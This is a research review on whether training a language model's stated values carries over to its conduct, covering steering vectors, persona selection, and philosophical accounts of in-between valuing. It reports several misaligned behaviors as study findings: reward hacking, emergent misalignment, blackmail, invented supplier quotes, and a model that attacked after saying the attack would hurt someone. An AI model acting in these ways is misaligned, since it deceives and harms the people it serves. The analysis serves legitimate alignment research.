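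After training on these documents, Llama gave substantially more consequentialist reasons, but only once it had also learned to cheat. So the documents had changed what it learned from later training, as the first set was supposed to do. Jose and Stastny also cite an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. Training a model on one then affected the other.

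They conclude that, at this scale, documents can form an association that guides later learning but can't reliably override one that already exists. In both experiments the model appeared to have accepted the documents, so it wasn't possible to tell from its stated opinions which set would have the intended effect. They compare this with OpenAI's finding that documents about good choices by AIs mostly improved answers to similar questions.

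The two experiments also measured different things, which makes them harder to compare. The successful one measured the reasons a model gave when answering ethical questions, while the unsuccessful one measured misconduct in simulated situations, including tests that required the model to act. The successful one may have worked because new associations are easier to create than old ones are to override, or because what a model says is easier to influence than what it does. Training a model on documents that link reward hacking with an unfamiliar action, such as always saving files in a certain folder, would help separate these explanations.

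Jose and Stastny also point out that the line between forming a link and overriding one isn't sharp. Documents that call reward hacking acceptable create a new link between cheating and helpfulness while opposing an old one between cheating and misconduct. The strength of the old link probably matters, and models may associate reward hacking unusually closely with bad behavior.

The researchers tested only one model on one set of programming problems, but they consider the small scale of the document training a bigger limitation. They used 200 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, and they trained a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights. Anthropic includes the idea behind inoculation prompts in Claude's constitution and trains Claude on that document, so a larger version of the method might work better.

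More resources don't seem to solve the general problem, however. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgment about Anthropic's training, not the result of a controlled experiment, and it doesn't contradict the success of training on advice. But it means that one such success is weak evidence that the next attempt to train a value will carry over to unfamiliar work.

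## What inside a model could link words and actions

Training that changes a model's words sometimes changes its conduct and sometimes doesn't, and behavioral tests alone can't explain the difference. Suppose that training on essays about honesty makes a model invent fewer supplier quotes. At least four kinds of change inside the model could produce this result:

- A shared direction: training adds roughly the same change to the model's activations on every topic, and that change affects both speech and action.
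- An inferred character: the model learns what sort of character it is playing, then talks and bargains as that character would.
- A stored statement: the model stores the claim that it is honest and recalls it when a task is relevant to it.
- Separate habits: the essays trained honest talk and honest bargaining independently, perhaps because some essays demonstrated both.

These explanations predict different patterns of success and failure.

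| Explanation | Where conduct should change | Where it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | On most topics, whatever character the model plays | Where speech and action depend on different directions |
| Inferred character | Wherever the model plays that character or a similar one | Under a very different name or role |
| Stored statement | Where something in the task prompts recall | Where nothing does, even if the model knows the statement |
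| Separate habits | Where the training text demonstrated the conduct | Everywhere else |

### Adding a vector to the activations

A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, its activations for each token form a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the list, raising some numbers and lowering others. To find a direction for caution, researchers can average the activations for cautious text and subtract the average for reckless text. They can then add the result at one layer while the model does something else:

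h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction (called a steering vector), and α sets how much of v to add. The model's weights stay the same. If the model now calls itself cautious and also turns down gambles, adding v is enough to change both what it says and what it does.

A rank-1 adapter does something similar by changing weights. In the product BA that it adds to a weight matrix W, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the layer computes, apart from a scaling constant:

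Wx + b(a·x)

The product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add or subtract some amount of b. If a·x is about the same for every input, the adapter works as a steering vector.

### How much one vector reproduces

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (July 2025), Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning works this way in Gemma 3 12B. One task was the training on risky or safe choices, which Gemma could report afterward. In another, they trained it on distances between real cities and "City 12345," then asked it about the disguised city. A third did the same with a disguised mathematical function.

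Adapters of rank 64 can change activations in 64 independent directions. Researchers recorded what each adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line, so the adapter had learned to add one direction even to text unrelated to its training.

They then trained a single vector from scratch for each task, without an adapter. These vectors matched or outperformed the adapters. Vectors extracted from the adapters also worked, but less reliably. The ten words that the extracted vector for safe choices favored most included "cautious" and "lowering".

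Training a model on gambles could therefore add a single vector that pushes it toward risk, so that it both takes more gambles and calls itself risk-seeking.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this work in November 2025 to insecure code and the game with a secret target word. With only a rank-1 adapter on one layer, the models' self-descriptions matched their training 100 percent of the time for risk, 85 percent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 percent for the two target words. With a single trained vector, the match was 87 percent for insecure code and 61 percent for the second target word, and the other two results were the same.

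The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and using either one for the other subject produced the right self-description only 10 to 22 percent of the time. When Bozoukov and colleagues removed what the risk vector shared with the code vector, it still worked at least 92 percent of the time. Each vector therefore probably carries one trait, and training doesn't seem to switch on a general ability to describe oneself. But they scored only what the models said, so they didn't show that the code vector also makes a model write insecure code.

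Wu and colleagues tested whether a direction found with one kind of response affects other kinds. For each belief, such as "I am incapable," they averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations on the 12 inventory items about automatic thoughts, the only kind of response they had trained. They then added this average difference to the original model's activations at one of three depths and one of three strengths.

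Applying a single direction inside the original model moved its answers about rules, coping, memory and other untrained subjects toward the intended belief. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answers also favored that belief over others of the same tone at 7 of the 9 combinations of depth and strength, compared with 5 of 9 in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The largest shifts were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points respectively, or 30 to 60 percent of the shifts from training. A single direction can therefore produce part of the effect of training, but much of it remains unexplained even at the best settings.

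Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the trained weights, using other training runs to estimate which part of an adapter was specific to its belief. In Llama, removing this part lowered the trained belief's share of choices with the right tone from 51.1 to 44.8 percent. A model with no preference would score 33.3 percent. Removing the part specific to another belief of the same tone lowered the share only to 49.9 percent. The results were similar in Qwen and weaker in Gemma.

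Both experiments measured answers to the inventory. Wu and colleagues didn't add the directions during the behavioral tasks, so their results don't show whether the "incapable" direction alone would make a model answer "I don't know" more often.

### Different directions for words and actions

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the same vectors on both words and actions and found little connection between the two. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and didn't fine-tune them. The models filled in two questionnaires and played two games, one with cards and one that involved pumping up a balloon. In both games, going further earns more but risks a loss.

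Vectors built from descriptions of personality, such as "seeks thrills and adventure," clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They did not clearly change play in any of the 40 combinations with games. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed play in all 16 combinations but only weakly affected questionnaire answers. Vectors built from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" often changed both. But when the researchers removed surface cues, mainly about large quantities, only 32 percent of these vectors' effect on play remained.

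They then combined a vector B that changes play with a vector S that changes self-description:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to a standard length

Here β sets the share of S, and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, play and self-description moved together in 91 percent of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

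This is strong evidence that a model's words and actions need not share a direction before training links them, but weaker evidence that the model has one general direction for describing risk and another for taking it. The vectors built from choices kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, so the card vector may represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than "take risks." That would explain why it barely affected the questionnaires.

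Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on many different scenarios whose right answers had mainly riskiness in common. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that such training can strengthen a weak link. Researchers could test this by measuring both directions in the same model before and after training on gambles.

Even after training, a behavior's direction doesn't always help a model describe that behavior. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), researchers added each trained behavior's direction, the average change it had left in the activations. Correct reports rose by 25 percentage points for one behavior but fell by 58 and 8 points for two others.

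### Inferring a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If training rewards the answer y to a prompt x, they ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predict that the Assistant will become more like that character. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

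new weight of character c ∝ old weight of c × p(y | x, c)

Suppose a model gives 90 percent weight to an honest trader, who invents a quote in 1 percent of negotiations, and 10 percent to a swindler, who does so in 50 percent. One invented quote raises the swindler's weight to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 percent. The swindler also lies about other things, so the dishonesty spreads. If the prompt had asked for an invented quote as part of a play, both characters would have supplied one, and the weights would hardly change. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows why an inoculation prompt can stop bad behavior from spreading.

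The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026). Researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. Half had a helpful character who, in some stories, started talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half had a dismissive character who, in some stories, talked about crows instead. A second set of stories swapped the quirks. When users later told the assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's quirk about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 percent. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became more common than the helpful one's, which a fixed tendency to talk about bees can't explain.

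Training on stories can also give a model a preference that no character states. In another experiment, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets and never complained about them, but had body language that suggested dislike. After training on these stories, Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories. The stories never stated the preference or showed anyone choosing between tasks, so Kimi had no such statement to store or choice to copy.

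The character explanation also predicts that a behavior will spread further if the model learns it while playing a character close to its usual one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this by training two small models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their default. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the behavior stayed tied to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

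They then changed this distance directly. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "Competitor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under that prompt. The difference in reward hacking rates between the training prompt and others was 2 percentage points, compared with 34.6 points higher under the training prompt when they skipped the first step. A similar process might help a value trained into a model under the name Claude carry over when the same model goes by other names.

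Wu and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their sentences had the most effect when presented as the model's own replies, even though Llama learned to predict them about equally well in every format, so it matters who seems to be speaking. But within each format, the model's judgments of itself, of Sam and of a stranger called Jordan changed by nearly the same amount, with a difference of at most 2.4 points. A direction that affects every topic explains this similarity better than a belief about one character does.

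### Stored statements and separate habits

The idea that a model stores a statement best explains the experiments with invented facts. If this is right, the model will fail when a prompt doesn't lead it to the statement. For example, a model that had learned that a particular person was mayor of Icardsville couldn't name that person when asked who the mayor was. The idea also fits the behavior of Mythos 5, which, when asked, said an attack would hurt a real person, but rarely considered this during the hacking task.

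Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give another reason to think that facts don't need a shared direction. They found that training on synthetic documents about cakes adds a constant direction. When they added more of it and asked a model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking instead. Mixing in two ordinary web pages for every synthetic document mostly removed this effect. It also weakened the implanted facts, substantially in one model but much less in the other two. Those two could apparently use the facts without a strong constant direction.

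However, a vector can also act like a stored fact. In the task with City 12345, Wang and colleagues added their vector only at the tokens of the city's name, so it supplied information about that city without changing every answer.

Stored statements can't explain much of what Wu and colleagues found, because their training sentences rarely named a belief. The advice that nearly ended blackmail also didn't work mainly by stating facts about Claude. Even when a model can recall a statement, that isn't always enough to change its actions. Jose and Stastny's model accepted documents in favor of reward hacking, but the documents didn't override what it had already learned to associate with cheating.

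If a model learned to answer questions about good conduct and to carry out tasks as separate habits, improving its answers needn't improve its work. This easily explains the cases where training a model's words didn't change its actions. Successful transfer is harder to explain this way, unless the training text also demonstrated the conduct. Such demonstrations could explain part of the advice result, because Claude sometimes left decisions to people in the advice it gave. They don't easily explain why the "incapable" models said "I don't know" more often, since their training text hardly ever contained that phrase.

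Different kinds of training therefore probably work in different ways. Training on invented facts seems most like storing statements, and training on stories seems most like giving the model evidence about a character. A shared direction best explains the effects of narrow training on choices or reactions in small models.

### What a shared direction shows

If adding a vector changes both a model's choices and its self-description, the vector is sufficient to cause both changes in that model, but the model may not normally produce its choices and self-description that way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that effective steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the two models tested. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect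 of steering didn't reverse. The vectors may have made certain outputs more likely without recreating the models' usual way of doing the task. In one model, vectors for other tasks worked about as well as the correct one.

The evidence also comes mostly from small models trained on one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no constant trace, so a single direction may explain little about a frontier model trained on a huge mixture of tasks. But Marks and colleagues cite a study of a larger model, GPT-4o, in which strengthening one internal feature increased emergent misalignment and weakening it had the opposite effect. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so the study supports the character explanation as much as the shared-direction explanation.

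Having a direction for honesty is also different from valuing honesty. On the dispositional account, a model that values honesty responds in suitable ways when honesty is at stake. A direction could make honest-sounding replies more likely everywhere without making the model plan honestly or accept a worse price to stay honest. Much of the change in Wu and colleagues' Llama model was general in this way, since it also appeared after the prompt "Say something." A model could also have all the dispositions that make up valuing honesty without any single direction producing them.

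### Separating a character from a direction

A direction can be part of how a model represents a character, so finding one doesn't rule out the character explanation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows how closely the two can be connected. It found a direction for the Assistant's preferences and used it to steer six different characters. On average, the chance of choosing a given task was about 5 percent when steering against it and 95 percent when steering toward it. But on open-ended prompts, the same direction seemed to make an evil character more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

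An experiment modeled on the bees and crows could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one model on stories in which helpful characters praise honest dealing and dismissive characters mock it. They would train a second model on the same stories with the opinions swapped, and no story in either set would show anyone bargaining. They would then have each model run a vending business twice, once prompted to be a helpful assistant and once prompted to be a dismissive one, and count the quotes it invented each time.

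Both models would train on the same opinions equally often. If this training adds a constant direction for honesty, the direction should be about the same in both, and the models should invent about equally many quotes under each prompt. If the models instead infer characters, the first should be more honest than the second when helpful, and less honest when dismissive. The researchers should also subtract each model's average change in activations and check whether this pattern remains. Showing that a newly trained vector can reproduce the pattern wouldn't be enough, because a constant vector can have effects that depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found one that made Gemma take risks only when a trigger was present, although they added it in the same place every time.

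## Would tight coupling make a model's valuing less in-between?

Suppose researchers found a model in which one mechanism produced both honest talk and honest bargaining, so that training either one reliably changed the other. One might conclude that this model either clearly valued honesty or clearly didn't, because tight coupling seems to rule out an obvious example of in-between valuing, a model that praises honesty and cheats its suppliers. No published work appears to make this argument, but someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's dispositional account could make it in two steps.

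First, mixed patterns should be rarer and less stable in a coupled model. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on tests of honest talk and 20 on tests of honest conduct. (All model scores in this section are invented.) A developer then raises its talk score by 70 points with training. If the transfer ratio is 0.1, its conduct score rises by 7, so the model ends at 90 for talk and 27 for conduct, a badly mixed pattern. If the ratio is 0.9, it ends at 90 and 83. To make the second model talk well and cheat, someone would have to train its conduct to be less honest, and if coupling also ran from actions to words, that training would lower its talk score too.

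The second step is that if words and actions change together, a model's good answers in an interview should be evidence that it also behaves well. This would help experimenters, who can interview a model about honesty in minutes but need much longer to build realistic negotiations. On the dispositional account, what a model says about its honesty is only a small part of valuing honesty, but coupling could make it a good indicator of the rest.

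Both steps are partly right, but they depend on where the model starts. Whether its valuing is in-between depends on its current pattern of dispositions, while coupling is about how training would change that pattern. Training could therefore break up a consistent pattern or preserve an inconsistent one.

### Agreement without coupling

A model could score 90 for both words and actions because a developer trained each separately, and still have a transfer ratio of 0 in both directions.

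On the dispositional account, this model clearly values honesty, at least as far as words and actions are concerned, because it nearly always speaks well of honesty and acts honestly. Schwitzgebel holds that a believer's causal history doesn't matter, except where a disposition requires a certain history. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that this model learned to talk from one set of examples and to bargain from another. A person might likewise learn to speak well of honesty at school and to practice it in the family shop.

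A value could be quite real even if one round of fine-tuning could split it in two. The dispositional account requires the pattern to be robust, which for Schwitzgebel means that it holds across a wide variety of situations. A model meets those situations with its weights unchanged. Retraining the weights is more like brain surgery than like a new situation. If an operation could make a woman speak coldly of her marriage while she went on working at it, that wouldn't show that she doesn't value the marriage today.

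A narrower version of the objection succeeds. If a person who values honesty becomes convinced that flattery is dishonest, she should start to flatter less. This link between what she affirms and what she does is part of valuing honesty, because the pattern includes drawing conclusions and acting on them. A model that agreed that flattery was dishonest, then flattered the user for the next hour, would lack part of the pattern. Mythos 5 showed something similar when it said that an attack would hurt a real person but attacked anyway.

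An experimenter can test for this link without changing the model's weights, by giving the model an argument and watching what it does next. The transfer ratio measures what happens when training changes the model. A high ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that the model acts on arguments it accepts, and the model whose words and actions were trained separately might act on them well.

### Coupling without agreement

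Even with a transfer ratio of 1 from words to actions, a model can keep a large gap between the two. Suppose a model scores 80 for words and 30 for actions, and training raises its word score by 10 points. It ends at 90 and 40, so the gap is still 50 points. With a ratio of 0.7, the same training takes it to 90 and 37, and the gap grows to 53.

| Words and actions before | Transfer ratio | Change in words | Words and actions after | Gap before | Gap after |
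|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 0 | +5 | 95 and 90 | 0 | 5 |
| 80 and 30 | 1 | +10 | 90 and 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 and 30 | 0.7 | +10 | 90 and 37 | 50 | 53 |

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let W be the score for words and A the score for actions. Training raises words by x points, and t is the transfer ratio, so actions rise by tx points:

gap after = (W + x) − (A + tx) = (W − A) + (1 − t)x

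When the words are ahead of the actions, training the words narrows the gap only if the ratio t is greater than 1. At 1 the gap stays the same, and below 1 it grows. The first step of the argument looked convincing because its example started with words and actions both at 20, so there was no gap.

To close the gap completely, the ratio would have to be:

t = 1 + (W − A) ÷ x

A model that scores 80 for words can gain at most 20 points, so t would have to be at least 1 + 50 ÷ 20, or 3.5. The ratio for Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of chatbots was about 0.15. The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays constant during training, which is unlikely as scores approach 0 or 100.

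Training the conduct reverses the rule. Let u be the transfer ratio from actions to words, and suppose training raises actions by y points:

gap after = (W − A) − (1 − u)y

The gap now narrows whenever u is less than 1, and it narrows fastest when words and actions are uncoupled. If a model starts at 80 for words and 30 for actions, raising actions by 50 points brings both to 80 when u is 0. When u is 0.4, the same training also raises words by 20 points, so words end at 100 and actions at 80, a gap of 20. Here tighter coupling leaves the model's words further from its actions, though its overall scores are higher.

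That last result also shows why the gap is a poor measure of how clearly a model values something. A model at 100 and 80 has more of the pattern than one at 80 and 80, even though its gap is larger. The model that went from 80 and 30 to 90 and 40 kept its gap but came somewhat closer to valuing honesty. A developer could narrow the gap by making the model value honesty less. With a ratio of 0.7, training the model to speak less highly of honesty by 30 points would take it from 80 and 30 to 50 and 9, shrinking the gap from 50 to 41.

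Coupling can spread damage as well as improvement. Suppose two models each score 90 for words and 90 for actions, and someone fine-tunes them on cynical conversations that lower their word scores to 40. The uncoupled model's action score stays at 90, while that of the model with a ratio of 1 also falls to 40. The coupled model's words and actions still agree, but its conduct is much less honest. A supplier would rather deal with the uncoupled model, even though its pattern is more mixed.

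### What an interview shows about conduct

The second step of the argument has a similar limit. A clock can run at exactly the right speed and still be an hour slow. Anyone who knows the error can use the clock, but its steady speed alone doesn't reveal the time. In the same way, a transfer ratio connects a change in words to a change in actions, and an experimenter needs a starting point to work out the level:

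predicted actions = A₀ + t(W − W₀)

Here W₀ and A₀ are the interview and conduct scores before training, and W is the new interview score. For the model that began with an interview score of 80, a conduct score of 30 and a ratio of 1, a new interview score of 90 predicts a conduct score of 40. An experimenter who had never tested the model's conduct might well have guessed 90.

Coupling is still useful once someone has measured a model's conduct. A company may train dozens of versions from one model, and if it has tested the original thoroughly, quick interviews could show which versions need more extensive tests. But the interviews predict conduct only when the later training resembles the training that produced the ratio. After retraining on correct answers, Vaugrante and colleagues' models rated themselves much less harmful, but their actual harmfulness fell by less. And if the later training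 targets conduct, an interview reflects the change only to the extent that training a model's actions also changes its words.

So a coupled model's words are best treated as evidence of how it has changed. They can support the claim that this version is probably more honest than the last one, even when they give no support to the claim that it values honesty.

### Two middling scores

Words and actions can also agree at a middling level. A model that scores 55 for words and 55 for actions has no gap, whatever its transfer ratio. It is still too honest for us to flatly deny that it values honesty, but not honest enough for us to flatly assert it. Tighter coupling between its words and actions wouldn't change that.

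The two scores also don't show whether the model's words and actions match in each kind of situation. Suppose there are 100 kinds of situation, and the model says it would be honest in 55 of them and is honest in 55. These could be the same 55. For example, the model might be honest with customers and dishonest with suppliers, and say so when asked. But the overlap could also be as small as 10 (55 + 55 − 100). The model would then be dishonest in 45 kinds of situation where it says it would be honest, and honest in another 45 where it says it would be dishonest.

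| Number of kinds of situation | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Promises honesty and is honest | 55 | 10 |
| Promises honesty and cheats | 0 | 45 |
| Expects to cheat and is honest | 0 | 45 |
| Expects to cheat and cheats | 45 | 0 |

Both models are in-between, but in different ways. The first has a limited value that it describes accurately, and "it values honesty toward customers" would be a reasonable and nearly complete description. The second can't be described so simply, and its statements are misleading as a guide to where it will cheat.

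Lee argues in *A Dispositional Account of Aversive Racism* that dispositional accounts like Schwitzgebel's handle such cases badly. She discusses people who consciously endorse racial equality but whose less favorable feelings toward a racial group lead them to discriminate in subtle ways. On Schwitzgebel's account, it isn't quite right to say either that such a person favors equality or that they don't, so the best description lists their particular dispositions. Lee objects that this leaves no room for ambivalence as an attitude in its own right. Psychologists want to say what ambivalent people have in common and how they will tend to behave, and a list of one person's dispositions doesn't do that.

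Her own account is also dispositional, but it uses the whole distribution of a person's responses. She imagines two people who report their moods many times over several weeks and have the same average. One is nearly always neutral, while the other swings between great happiness and great sadness. Describing them by their averages would miss the most important difference. Someone who is ambivalent about a group likewise differs from someone who is indifferent to it. Lee thinks that if the swings are a stable feature of the person, they amount to an attitude, which predicts behavior over many occasions but not on any single one.

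On this view, a model can have a definite attitude of ambivalence about honesty. Coupling doesn't settle whether it does, because a coupled model and an uncoupled one can have the same distribution of responses today. Coupling also doesn't remove ambivalence. The model that went from 80 and 30 to 90 and 40 became more honest on average, but it stayed just as divided because the gap between its scores was still 50 points.

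The disagreement with Schwitzgebel may be smaller than it looks. Lee notes that Schwitzgebel would allow such an attitude once ordinary people had a stereotype for it. People who say that a company "pays lip service to honesty" arguably have one already, and it fits a model at 80 and 30 quite well. Lee also leaves open how to combine different tests into one distribution. This would be a serious problem for models, since a set of 1,000 interview questions and 50 negotiations would mostly measure what the model says.

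### What coupling leaves out

Even a model with high scores and tight coupling could have an in-between value for reasons that neither number measures. For example, its conduct may depend on its role. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, a regional manager who owes his career partly to favors from an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred tells his wife that he is grateful, and he tries to work up the feeling before he and Bertie meet. At the same moment, he is disposed to react gratefully if Bertie looks rumpled and insecure, and ungratefully if Bertie looks sleek and confident. His dispositions "splinter," as Schwitzgebel puts it, and waiting for him to make up his mind won't resolve this.

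A model can splinter in the same way even when its words and actions agree. Suppose it scores 95 on both under its own name and 40 on both when a business gives it another name. An experimenter who tested it only under its own name would find a clear value. The transfer ratio could be 1 within each role while nothing carried over from one role to the other. This is plausible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under randomly chosen names. To make the valuing less in-between, training would have to carry over between roles as well as between words and actions.

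The model's reasoning may also not fit with valuing honesty. For example, an assistant might bargain honestly only because documents had taught it that suppliers check quotes. It would then lack much of the cognitive part of valuing honesty. But the documents might still raise its talk of honesty and its honest conduct together, with a ratio near 1, because both would depend on its belief that liars get caught.

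Experience is a harder problem. Schwitzgebel thinks that an entity with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. He imagines someone who acts in every way as if plaid dungarees were hideous. If the person felt secret delight on seeing a pair, most people would hesitate to say that the person believed they were hideous. If the person felt nothing at all, people would probably disagree about whether the belief was there. By the same reasoning, a model could be honest in every role, for the right reasons, and still lack an important part of the pattern that makes up valuing.

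Not everyone gives feelings this role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls Schwitzgebel's view "wide dispositionalism," because it counts experience among the relevant dispositions, and contrasts it with a narrow version that doesn't. It argues that, on the narrow version, a range of artificial systems could have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* also says that an agent could conceivably act out of duty without feeling any pleasure, as an ideal follower of Kant might. If so, pleasure isn't essential to moral desires. But someone who acts this way may still have other experiences, such as a sense of what duty requires, so the example doesn't show that valuing needs no experience at all.

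If a model has no experience, then on Schwitzgebel's view its valuing is in-between, however well it behaves. If nobody knows whether it has experience, nobody knows whether its valuing is clear or in-between. No measurement of coupling can settle this, because the transfer ratio compares two kinds of output and would be the same whether or not the model felt anything.

### Valuing with an asterisk

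Schwitzgebel's notion of belief* avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require experience. A system believes* something if it has the right behavioral dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that reduce to behavioral ones. Schwitzgebel says future AI systems could be paradigm believers* but at best in-between believers.

He doesn't define "valuing*," but his conditions for belief* suggest how to do it. A model would value* honesty if it:

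- consistently endorsed honesty when someone asked;
- tended to act honestly in tasks where honesty was relevant, even if nobody mentioned it;
- rarely said or did things that a reader would naturally take as contempt for honesty;
- drew the consequences, for example by treating a misleading chart as a kind of lie;
- kept doing all this over time, unless it met good reasons to change.

The second condition involves the larger change. For belief*, the model has to rely on the fact in other text it writes, while for valuing* it has to give things up, such as a better price.

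A model at 90 and 90 with fitting reasoning in every role would clearly value* honesty, whether or not its words and actions were coupled. A model at 80 and 30 would be only an in-between case of valuing* it, even with a ratio of 1. The last condition seems most closely related to coupling, but it concerns how the model responds to arguments and pressure. A coupled model could give in to a persistent user in both words and conduct, while an uncoupled one held firm in both.

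Schwitzgebel also says that an attribution of belief* needs to be only good enough for the purpose at hand. He imagines a robot that assists a nurse. Asking whether the robot knows where a patient's pills are is useful because a robot that knows will go straight to the drawer instead of searching. No one has to settle first whether it is conscious. For a shop owner who wants to know whether a model will invent quotes, valuing* is likewise enough. Someone who wants to know whether the model would mind having to lie needs to know about experience. Schwitzgebel expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk, which would make the two questions easy to confuse.

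### If sincere endorsement is enough

These verdicts all depend on a dispositional account, and other theories would classify the same models differently. The philosophers who defend those theories write mostly about belief and don't discuss coupling, so we have to infer what they would say about valuing in coupled and uncoupled models.

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) defines "intellectualism" as the view that sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke proposed that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes the claim it expresses. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, "whether or not one is willing to act, speak, or reason accordingly."

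Schwitzgebel tests the view on Daniel, a graduate student who passionately defends the claim that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone. Daniel tips generously and tries to be kind to restaurant staff, but he is condescending. He corners a man clearing tables to assure him that the job is as valuable as philosophy. He steps aside in hallways for well-dressed people. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people like Daniel do believe what they endorse, and they attribute their contrary behavior to habits, emotions and mental associations that aren't beliefs.

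If the same approach applied to valuing, a model at 80 and 30 that sincerely endorsed honesty would value it, and its cheating would be a kind of weakness. Its valuing would hardly be in-between. Coupling between its words and actions would matter only as evidence of sincerity. If training changed only what a model said about honesty, an intellectualist might suspect that it was reciting. Cohen's definition requires a feeling, so anyone who accepts it can't classify a model without first finding out whether the model feels anything. Intellectualism therefore doesn't avoid the question of experience.

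Schwitzgebel's main objection is practical. When a case meets some criteria for belief and fails others, the facts don't settle how to classify it, so philosophers should choose the classification that draws attention to what matters. He thinks how people live matters more than what they endorse. An intellectualist could reply that endorsement matters too, since a person who endorses equality can at least see her own conduct as a failure and try to improve. This reply is weaker for a model that bargains unsupervised, because its endorsement protects a supplier only if something causes it to notice that its conduct conflicts with what it endorses and to correct that conduct.

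### If valuing is a stored state

Representationalists identify a belief with an internal representation that plays a certain role in the system. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, agree that a person's dispositions are evidence of her beliefs, but only because the beliefs partly cause them. They think Schwitzgebel mistakes these effects for the beliefs themselves.

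Moore and Botterill's main argument is that a belief has no typical effects of its own, because what it leads to depends on everything else the person believes and wants. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates believed it and drank. Someone who believes it is 6:30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. They compare defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between two places by how long each means of transport takes to cover it.

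This argument seems weaker against a dispositional account of valuing. Moore and Botterill accept that personality traits such as greed have typical effects, and they object only to treating beliefs the same way. Valuing honesty is more like being greedy than like believing it is 6:30. A person who values honesty may lie to save a life, but usually behaves in a recognizable way.

If valuing is nevertheless a stored state, coupling is evidence about that state. When training a model's talk also changes its bargaining, one explanation is that training changed a representation that both draw on. A model at 80 and 30 with tight coupling might then have a single, definite value that a stronger aim, such as profit, usually outweighs in negotiations. An uncoupled model at 90 and 90 would be more puzzling, because it might have one state that guides talk and another that guides action, and it would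 be unclear which, if either, represents honesty as something to pursue. So the uncoupled model, which most clearly values honesty on the dispositional account, could be the more doubtful case on the representationalist account.

A model's words and actions could be weakly coupled even if they drew on a shared state. Moore and Botterill distinguish storage from access, following the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. After 20 years, a man may be unable to recall an old friend's name but still pick it out from a list, so he has stored the name but can't always access it. People with blindsight say they can't see objects in part of their visual field, yet they can steer around them. A model could similarly have a representation of honesty that guides its answers but that it seldom accesses during a long task. Tight coupling wouldn't prove that a shared state exists either, since adding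 one direction to a model's activations on every topic could also change both its words and its actions.

Schwitzgebel argues that representationalism forces a yes or no answer in cases that don't have one. Moore and Botterill deny this. They say a representation may work only in some circumstances, or be available only to some parts of a mind, and they see no need for a rule about when it becomes a belief of the whole person. So valuing could be in-between on their theory too, except that something inside the model would explain why.

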